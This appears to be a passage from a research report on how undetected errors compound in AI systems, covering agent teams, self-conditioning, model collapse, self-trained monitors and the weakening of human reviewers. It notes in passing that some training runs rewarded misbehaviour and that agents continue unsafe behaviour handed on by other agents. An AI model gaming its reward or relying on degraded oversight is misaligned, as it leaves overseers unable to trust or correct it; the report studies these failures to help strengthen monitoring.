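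In a later analysis of 14 years of outages, *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, Dobson (2018) fitted a curve to the number of generations in each cascade. From this curve, the estimated chance of a cascade reaching ten or more generations is 3.7% during storms and 0.4% at other times. Even with storms excluded, the chance of a further generation rises as a cascade continues, so storms don't fully explain the rise, though other shared causes may.

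Self-exciting processes apply the same idea in continuous time. Each event raises the rate of further events, and this effect fades with time. Seismologists use these processes to model earthquakes and their aftershocks. The threshold is the same, with each event triggering one further event on average. It is also still difficult to distinguish events that trigger one another from events that share a cause.

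Branching processes do not model the mechanism of failure. Qi and colleagues note that theirs represents none of the physics of an outage. It can predict how many lines will fail, but it cannot identify which ones or show what an operator should do.

### Overload and migration towards the boundary

The published model most similar to the tipping-point equation is a simulation of people under pressure in *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002). It draws on accounts of disasters such as the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, where a series of ordinary interruptions wore down a cockpit crew's ability to cope. In the model, interruptions wait in a backlog until somebody resolves them, and a growing backlog creates stress. Moderate stress makes people work faster, which shrinks the backlog. Beyond a certain point, stress makes them slower and more error-prone, so the backlog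 grows and creates more stress.

In Rudolph and Repenning's simulation, the organisation absorbed a 100% increase in the rate of interruptions lasting one minute, but a 120% increase of the same length made it collapse, and it did not recover when the rate returned to normal. *Why Good Projects Go Bad* (Taylor, Ford and Johnson, 2005) applies similar reasoning to single development projects, where rework can overwhelm progress.

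These simulations show that a brief overload can in principle do permanent damage, but Rudolph and Repenning built their model from case studies and psychological theory and did not fit it to measurements. They acknowledge that experimental evidence for its central assumption, that performance first rises and then falls with stress, is disputed. Their model also differs from the equation above in assuming that people know about the interruptions they have to deal with and discover mistakes immediately. People aren't stressed by faults they don't know about, so undetected faults would have to weaken detection by some other route, for instance by corrupting the examples used to tune a checker, or by causing visible incidents that take up reviewers' time.

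Rasmussen offers an explanation for why checks weaken even without a shock. He pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents happen. Managers demand efficiency to avoid the first boundary, and workers look for the least effort to avoid the second. Both pressures push work towards the third. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and they tend to keep the ones that save money or effort.

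Several layers of defence can make this migration harder to see. If one person skips a check, the other checks usually prevent any harm, so the shortcut has no visible consequence and becomes normal. How much danger it creates depends on which shortcuts people in other departments have taken, and nobody sees them all. Rasmussen traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to such a combination. Separate decisions about added equipment, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, a change of harbour and time pressure had already created the conditions for the accident before the final mistake. In the equation, Rasmussen's migration is a slow fall in d or a slow rise in c, which brings the tipping point closer while the backlog barely changes.

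Rasmussen doubted that adding a safety margin would help for long, because people adapt to it and use it up. Safety campaigns work only while the pressure continues. He preferred to make the boundaries visible and let people practise working near them. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulates his account and reproduces the behaviour he described. The simulation is evidence that the account is coherent, but not that organisations behave this way.

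### Which parameters have researchers measured for AI?

The number of new faults, λ, is the easiest to measure, at least where somebody knows the right answers. Researchers can also measure the detection rate, d, on test cases with known errors, as in the studies of AI judges, but it is much harder to measure in a running system.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, measured something related to b by planting an error among six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks and tracking its spread. When each agent could message two others, a planted error led directly to 0.667 further errors on average. The average was 1.333 with four links per agent and 1.667 with five. Both of these averages are above the threshold of one, but an error in a group of six soon runs out of new agents to reach, and on the 12 tasks that the researchers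 followed to the end, it reached only a third of the other agents at either level.

The results for correction conflict. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted rates of spread and correction to teams of agents arranged in several ways. An error grows at first if its rate of spread, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are linked, exceeds the rate of correction. The fitted correction rates were between zero and 2.5% a round, which means that agents almost never dropped the planted claim. (With values so close to zero, the ratio of spread to correction is unreliable, so Xie and colleagues compare the two sides directly instead.)

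But *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors shrank as models passed their answers along a chain. Across three agents, a score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, although factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%. These were mostly the models' own errors, whereas Xie and colleagues followed a single planted claim. Whatever the reason, the direction of the effect evidently depends on the set-up, so it isn't safe to assume that AI agents amplify errors by default.

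These experiments last for a few rounds of one task. A value of b for the insurer would have to cover weeks of operation, including errors that return later through stored records or training data, and nobody appears to have measured that for a whole system. Xing and Lin list mapping the dependencies between an AI system's layers as an open research problem. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how readily agents continue unsafe behaviour handed to them by another agent, but did not establish how often such behaviour starts naturally or show a self-sustaining cascade.

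The parameter c is the least known. Evidence that human reviewers catch less over time relates their performance to hours or workload, not to the number of faults everybody has missed. Because the tipping point depends entirely on c, it remains a hypothesis for AI systems.

### Can such a model be wrong?

A feedback model with several free parameters can fit almost any history. An analyst can raise b if incidents increase, assume the detection rate was above the threshold if they level off, and assume the system tipped if they jump. Even a constant backlog of 20 has more than one explanation. It fits λ = 10 and b = 0.5, as in the example above, but it fits equally well if missed faults cause no others and 20 new ones arrive each week.

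In *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, Liu (2026) proposes that disorder in agent systems grows exponentially, and sorts more than 130 failure descriptions from other researchers' lists into five types that the theory is supposed to explain. The law applies whenever "a sufficient subset" of 22 properties is present. If a system stayed stable, as did the chains in which Jamshidi and colleagues saw errors shrink, that wording would make it easy to say the system lacked enough of the properties. Because the theory can fit every failure on the lists, fitting them does not test it.

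The fit to the blackout data is better evidence, but it has a related weakness. Dobson and Carreras used ten years of records to estimate how outages spread, and their model then reproduced the cascade sizes in those same records. This shows that the model is consistent with the data. A stronger test would be to estimate the parameters in one place and use them to predict what happens in another.

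Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran this kind of test on teams of AI agents. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input contained an error. They then held those estimates fixed and combined them along the team's workflow to predict the effect on the final answer in new cases, without adjusting the result to match the system as a whole. The predicted and observed effects had an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly. Rank correlation measures only how well the predictions order the conditions, so the predicted sizes could still be wrong. The test also covered single tasks with injected errors and did not include detection that weakens over time.

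The most informative experiment on a system in operation would be to disturb it and watch it recover. A steady backlog of 20 faults could arise whether or not missed faults cause new ones, but adding 40 harmless, labelled faults would distinguish the two explanations. If missed faults cause new ones, 30 extra faults would remain after a week, including descendants of the added faults; if they don't, 20 extra faults would remain. Engineers would have to trace which faults caused which, since timing alone can't distinguish a cascade from a shared cause.

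To measure c, the insurer could tune one copy of its checker on ordinary closed claims and another on claims that auditors had corrected, then test both on the same known errors. If the copies did equally well after many rounds of tuning, missed errors in the tuning data would not be weakening detection, and a constant detection rate would be the better assumption.

Large cascades would still be hard to predict because they are rare. Dobson calculated that when the chance of a large cascade is around 0.5%, estimating it to within a factor of 1.5 takes about 1,000 recorded cascades. Utilities routinely collect such records, timing every outage to the minute. No operator of AI systems appears to have published comparable records.

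## Missed errors that return as context, data or training signal

In the recursive model, b is the number of further faults that each undetected fault causes in a week. For b to be above zero, an old error has to become an input to later work. An AI agent may reread its own mistake seconds after making it, or pass it on to another agent. The mistake may also sit in a database for months and then become part of the next model's training data.

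### One error in a hundred steps

According to a popular argument, AI agents will always fail at long tasks because their errors compound. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each step has a 1% chance of error and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of success falls below one half at step 69.

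This assumes that errors are never repaired. If the agent or a monitor catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. The chance of success over 100 steps is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and it stays above one half until step 693. Repairing nine errors in ten therefore has the same effect as cutting the agent's error rate to a tenth.

The 37% figure also depends on every step being equally risky. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that most of what a language model writes follows almost automatically from the preceding text, and that errors are concentrated in a few key places. If only ten of the hundred steps have a 1% risk of error and the rest have none, the agent succeeds 90% of the time without any repair.

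*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recordings of agents using websites and desktop software. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. In one group of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. Small models do much worse. In tests described in *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B later repaired only 18.7% of its faulty steps.

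The table combines these repair rates with the invented 1% error rate to illustrate how much repair matters. The repair rates come from different tasks, so the table doesn't rank the models.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success falls below half at step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 |
| 18.7% (Qwen3-8B) | 44% | 85 |
| 45.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 58% | 128 |
| 65.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 71% | 203 |
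| 90% | 90% | 693 |

Partial repair may help less than the table suggests. In the recordings, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Some of that difference probably arises because hard tasks produce more errors and make each one harder to fix.

It is also unclear whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that a constant risk fitted the available results. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk declines. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 5% risk at every step and half carry 0.2%. The average risk among surviving runs starts at 2.6% and falls to about 0.23%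 after 100 steps, because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by then. The average falls even though the risk within each task stays constant, and the same effect could hide a rising risk.

### Mistakes that stay in view

A language model chooses each step by reading its context, the text of the task so far, which includes its own earlier mistakes. A missed error can therefore affect later steps, whereas this report has so far treated errors as either ruining the task or disappearing.

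*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's earlier mistakes cause more mistakes. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On every turn, the model saw a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best in that test, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns.

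Models can also get worse because the text gets longer. To separate this effect from that of past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of past errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

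The 37% chance of a run with no errors is the same with or without self-conditioning, because the context contains no mistakes until the first error. Self-conditioning affects how badly the run goes after that, depending on how strong the effect is and how long it lasts.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models made an error on 3.1% of the steps that followed a correct step and on 8.9% of those that followed an error. The rate almost triples after an error, but most steps follow a correct one, so the long-run error rate rises from 3.1% to just 3.3% if only the previous step matters. Each error directly adds about 0.06 further errors, far below the threshold of one at which a cascade can sustain itself. Even 0.06 may be too high, since some errors probably occur together because that part of the problem is hard, not because one caused the next.

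An error that stays in view for the rest of the task could do more damage. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple approximation. If every step starts with an error risk q, and each earlier error adds a further risk e to every later step, then

risk at step t ≈ q × (1 + e)ᵗ⁻¹

With q at 1% and e at one percentage point, the risk reaches 2.7% by step 100. With e at five percentage points, the formula gives a risk above 100% before step 100, so it no longer applies. Nobody has fitted e to data, and the formula leaves out repair, but it shows that a small, lasting effect can matter more than a large one that fades after a single step.

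#### What newer models changed

Larger models were still prone to self-conditioning, but models trained to reason before answering did much better. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in their history, even when every past answer was wrong. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Thinking models also make fewer mistakes in the first place. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, that would be about one error in 10,000 steps, and GPT-5 is already an old model. But the task is only addition, and a 1% error rate may still be realistic for harder steps.

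Thinking is less effective when the model has to engage with the mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. On 13 of the harder problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 18.8%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%, and on some other problem sets their accuracy did not fall. Telling models that the solution was wrong generally did not remove the effect. When the researchers compared the structure of answers to an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions still resembled the wrong ones.

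Asking a model to check its own work can make its answers less accurate. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) separates how often a revision corrects wrong answers from how often it spoils right ones. Suppose each round of revision corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. Accuracy then moves towards 20 / (20 + 5), or 80%, so a model that starts at 60% improves and one that starts at 90% gets worse. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, self-correction by five non-thinking models improved 233 answers and worsened 342. The damage was greatest on easy questions, where the models had more right answers to spoil.

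Another approach is to remove the error from the model's context. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing models only the last few turns, although this works only for tasks that don't depend on anything earlier. *AgentRewind* (2026) lets an agent return to a state before the error, and raised success rates on long tasks. But deleting every trace of an error could also delete information that would help the agent later. In the recordings that Duan and colleagues studied, agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. They may have learned from the first recovery, or they may already have been good at fixing that type of error.

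### Errors that pass between agents

Some companies divide work among several agents, hoping they will catch one another's mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task set. All had the same tools and total computing budget.

In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has a lead agent and some direct discussion between agents. The last column below is calculated from the average success rates.

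| Structure | Error amplification in the working record | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents generated, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, as they failed only 18% more often than a single agent. Agents in these teams exchange no messages, so one agent's error can't have misled another, and the problem must be that nobody compared their results. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification measure did not by itself predict success.

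The type of task mattered far more than the average effect of working in a team. Centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent teams scored 70.0% lower. A lead agent reduced some errors, particularly failures to use facts the team had already established. But hybrid teams introduced misunderstandings and conflicts between agents, at a rate of 12.4%.

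Xie and colleagues, whose fitted rates of correction were close to zero, tracked whether a particular error spread, which the success rates don't show. In each of six popular software frameworks, they put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the instructions of a team's first agent. In five of the six, every agent eventually relied on the notice, including in teams where one agent was a reviewer. In two frameworks built around a central agent, an error that started with that agent reached the whole team, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of the team in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

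These results are close to a worst case, because agents generally follow their instructions. When Xie and colleagues put a plainly worded false claim in an ordinary message instead, it rarely affected the final result, although in one setting it did 46.7% of the time. Deliberately disguised claims spread much more widely. An accidental error could resemble either kind, depending on how authoritative it looks.

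A monitoring gap remains when a system detects an error but nothing acts on the alert. Xie and colleagues built a software layer that checks each claim and sends false ones back for correction. When they left the checking on but turned off the blocking, only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2.2% for teams with no protection.

A visible failure is easier to contain. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a team of agents that post findings to a shared store and never wait for one another. Adding an agent that returned only error messages left the score of seven healthy agents unchanged at 19.4%. The broken agent posted nothing to the store, so it gave the others no false findings to build on.

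### Records that become data for the next model

When an agent finishes a task, the text of that task may disappear, but the results often stay in a database, where errors can cause trouble later. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues studied this slower route in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021) by interviewing 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and parts of Africa. About 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with data leads to a series of harmful effects. Practitioners often discovered the problem long after it began, since a model can train without difficulty on bad data. The interviews show that practitioners are familiar with such cascades, but they don't measure what share of data problems lead to one.

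More recent systems search a company's documents and pass what they find to a language model, so bad data can cause wrong answers without any retraining. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems with several AI components. In one incident, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new model for comparing texts, but the system kept using the old model for users' queries. The search returned mostly irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

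Failures grew as they passed through later components in 34% of the incidents Paul and Nandy studied, and 51% involved output that was wrong but passed every health check. Silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The percentages probably exaggerate how often faults spread, because the study included only incidents that affected users or triggered an alert to an on-call engineer, and so left out faults that somebody quietly corrected.

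#### When a correct warning spoils the data

Even a correct prediction can damage the next model. Suppose 100 hospital patients share a dangerous pattern of test results, and 60 of them would die without extra treatment. A model warns about all 100, doctors act, and 30 of the 60 survive. The hospital's records now show only 30 deaths among these patients. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it estimates the risk at 30% instead of 60%. It may then stop warning about such patients, although their risk without extra treatment is still 60%.

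Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), using the records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients for whom it correctly raises no alarm. The loss depended on how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. Using one model could also degrade the data used to train another. A model that predicted deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if developers built it after the hospital had started using a model for kidney injury.

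The researchers had to assume how doctors would respond in this simulation. It still suggests that recording every warning and what the staff did about it would let developers distinguish a patient who was never in danger from one whom the warning saved.

#### Model collapse

A model's outputs can also become training data directly, as when developers collect text from a web that already contains a lot of machine-written material. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the possible result. Each generation of models learns from a finite sample of the previous generation's output, and rare types of record can drop out of the sample by chance. If 1% of records are of a rare type and the next model learns from 100 records, the chance that none of them is of that type is 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is again 37%. A type that disappears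 can't return, because the new model had no examples of it to learn from. Over many generations the output becomes less varied and eventually has little in common with the original data.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. Quality declined over successive generations, but only slightly when they kept 10% of the original text in the training data.

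Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't usually throw away their old data. If each generation's output is added to everything that came before, the nth generation's output makes up about 1/n of the total. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved that the nth generation then adds error in proportion to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times its starting level, however many generations follow. If each generation's data replaced the previous generation's, the error would grow without limit. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

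*Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested an intermediate case, in which all the data accumulate but each new model has only enough compute to train on a fixed amount of it. Quality declined slowly instead of collapsing. So keeping the original data largely prevents model collapse, and the more alarming predictions apply when developers discard that data, which they can easily avoid doing.

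When a system is trained on its own output, keeping old data preserves whatever the original records got right, but it can't correct a label that was wrong from the start or supply examples of a type of insurance fraud that first appeared last month. The training signal may also be something other than a record. Some developers train models on human approvals, including any that reviewers gave by mistake, and some of OpenAI's training runs rewarded misbehaviour.

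These loops become shorter when a system updates itself from its own experience. Pan and colleagues recommend assigning a new version number to every update the system keeps and running new tests, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

### A monitor that learns from what it missed

The insurer's checker learns from closed claims, where a wrong decision is labelled correct if both the checker and the reviewer missed the error. The checker's later decisions about each type of error therefore depend on how the company's earlier checks labelled it.

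Suppose the checker catches 30% of misread invoices and the reviewer catches 40% of the rest, so that together they label 58% of the misread invoices as wrong. If retraining teaches the checker to give each recognisable type of claim the label it most often received, the checker will improve by learning from its own imperfect records, because it will then reject every misread invoice.

If the reviewer caught only 20% of the misread invoices that the checker missed, the two together would label 44% of all misread invoices as wrong. Because that is less than half, retraining would then teach the checker to accept every misread invoice. The reviewer would have to catch more than about 29% of what the checker misses to prevent this.

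The failure is harder to reverse than to prevent. Once the checker accepts all misread invoices, only the reviewer can label any of them as wrong, so the reviewer has to catch more than half for the next retraining to correct the checker. A reviewer who caught 35% would have prevented the failure but can't reverse it. Real models don't follow the majority label this rigidly, and a misread invoice may be hard to tell apart from a good one, but the example shows why a second source of labels matters.

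The same records also overstate the checker's detection rate, and the overstatement grows as the reviewer misses more of the errors that got past the checker. Suppose the checker catches 160 of 200 errors, a true detection rate of 80%. If the reviewer catches 30 of the other 40, the company knows about 190 errors, and the checker's detection rate appears to be 84%. If the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the checker, and so catches only 10 of the 40, the company knows about 170 errors, and the rate appears to be 94%.

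Some monitors use no labelled examples and raise an alert when a record looks unusual compared with a baseline, the reference level for normal behaviour. Suppose 2% of last month's records were faulty and looked more unusual than any good record, and engineers set the alert threshold so that 99% of that month's records would have passed. The threshold will then fall in the middle of the faulty records, and the monitor will miss half of such faults. It would have caught them all if the baseline had contained only good records.

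This loop can correct itself if engineers remove the records that the monitor flags before they set the next threshold. That threshold will then be lower, and the monitor will catch nearly all the faults. If they leave the flagged records in, the monitor will keep missing half the faults for as long as faults make up 2% of the records.

The most reliable protection is a set of cases that somebody has checked without relying on the monitor's verdict. Building this set takes a lot of auditing because missed errors are rare. When 30 wrong decisions a day get past both of the insurer's checks, they make up about 0.3% of the claims that go out, so auditors choosing claims at random would have to examine about 33,000 to find 100 missed errors.

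## Human reviewers who catch less over time

In the examples so far, the insurer's human reviewer catches a fixed share of errors, such as 75% in the first. The share that real reviewers catch varies with how long they have been working, how often they find errors, how much they trust the system and how well they still know the work.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained part of the problem in *Ironies of automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but the operators get less practice and know less about what the process is doing. A more reliable machine can make this worse, because the operators intervene less often.

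### Watching for something that rarely happens

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection during a long watch. Bainbridge cited experiments suggesting that even highly motivated people can keep an effective watch for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in such experiments soon vanish, while a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An insurance claim also stays on the screen, so the half-hour figure may not apply to someone reviewing claims. It is probably more relevant to someone watching an AI agent work in real time.

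Even a fresh reviewer tends to miss more faults when faults are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 by having people search simulated baggage for targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that study missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner.

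When targets are rarer, reviewers miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. In 1,000 images, a 7% miss rate on 500 targets means 35 misses, while a 30% miss rate on 10 targets means three. It therefore still makes sense to reduce errors before they reach the reviewer. If the insurer improved its checker so that 10 errors a day reached the reviewer instead of 40, and the reviewer's detection rate then fell from 75% to 50%, five errors a day would get out. That is half the original ten, but twice what the company would expect if the detection rate had stayed the same. The larger danger is that the AI system could suddenly get worse while the reviewer still expects to find almost nothing.

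Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. According to HealthManagement's summary (*even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*), they missed 12% of the cancers, while 30% of the same cancers had been missed in the clinic. A test session differs from clinical work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

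How often a type of fault occurs also affects whether reviewers catch it. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who is good at finding misread invoices might therefore be poor at finding an error that the AI system has just started making.

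People don't always miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses were easy to reduce by letting people correct their answers, which suggests that some misses are hasty responses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

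How well people detect faults may depend more on how common they believe faults are than on how common faults actually are. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, improved detection by adding extra targets to a search task, and concluded that this worked by making targets seem more common. If so, a reviewer who never learns of the errors that got through, and so thinks errors are rarer than they are, could therefore search less carefully and miss more. This would be a human version of the tipping-point mechanism in the recursive model, but it is an inference that the experiment did not test.

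### Trusting the system and tiring of its requests

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, is easy to confuse with ordinary difficulty in finding errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), for example, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. They may have trusted the agent too much or lacked a good way to test its work.

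Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients also missed most of the planted errors, catching between a quarter and a third, according to a study by Biro and colleagues that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites. To measure automation bias, researchers would need to know how many of the same errors doctors catch in messages they believe a colleague wrote.

People can also give an AI system too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people under-responded to AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Yet they put in less effort when the AI prediction was confident. A reviewer can therefore be sceptical of a system in general and still check its confident predictions less carefully.

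Approval fatigue comes from too many requests for attention, whereas the vigilance decrement comes from too few events. An AI agent may ask permission before each command or file change, and a user who has approved dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites developers' accounts of how dull and hard to follow this work becomes. Such accounts can't show how many errors people let through, and neither can a high approval rate, since a careful reviewer would also approve 99% of requests if 99% were sound.

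Evidence from ordinary work is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most of the research as either conceptual argument or controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks.

### Does working with AI erode skill?

The best-known evidence for deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on automation, comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors who used this software became worse at finding adenomas when working without it.

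The researchers studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

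The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including AI-assisted ones, rose from 795 to 1,382, so both the mix of patients and the doctors' workload changed. Rates fell most at the centres where they were highest initially, which would be expected if those high rates were partly luck. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

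The results with AI are also puzzling. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is above the unaided rate in the same months but below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. If only unaided skill had declined, the AI-assisted rate should have been at least as high as the earlier one. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it is another reason to suspect that the patients or working conditions had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest, based on this result, that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already suffered from using AI.

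*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

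| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are consistent with a small decline, but not with one as large as Poland's. The apparent lasting gain among less experienced doctors could easily be due to chance, and some of them performed few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. A modest decline while people use AI is plausible, but there is little evidence so far of a permanent one.

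### When weak approvals train the system

Mitchell and colleagues combine these mechanisms in the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that using and supervising AI agents wears down the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. They also propose a feedback loop in which tired or disengaged people approve work they have not properly examined, developers treat the approvals as evidence of success, and training pushes the system towards whatever gets approved. The system could then produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken review further.

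Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, of which 20 are faulty. An attentive reviewer approves 95% of the sound plans and 25% of the faulty ones, so about 6% of the approved plans are faulty. A tired reviewer approves 98% of the sound plans and 90% of the faulty ones, so about 19% are faulty. The tired reviewer's approvals are almost useless as a training signal, because the approved plans are hardly better than the full set, of which 20% are faulty. When the reviewer is tired, a plan's confident tone could affect approval more than its correctness does.

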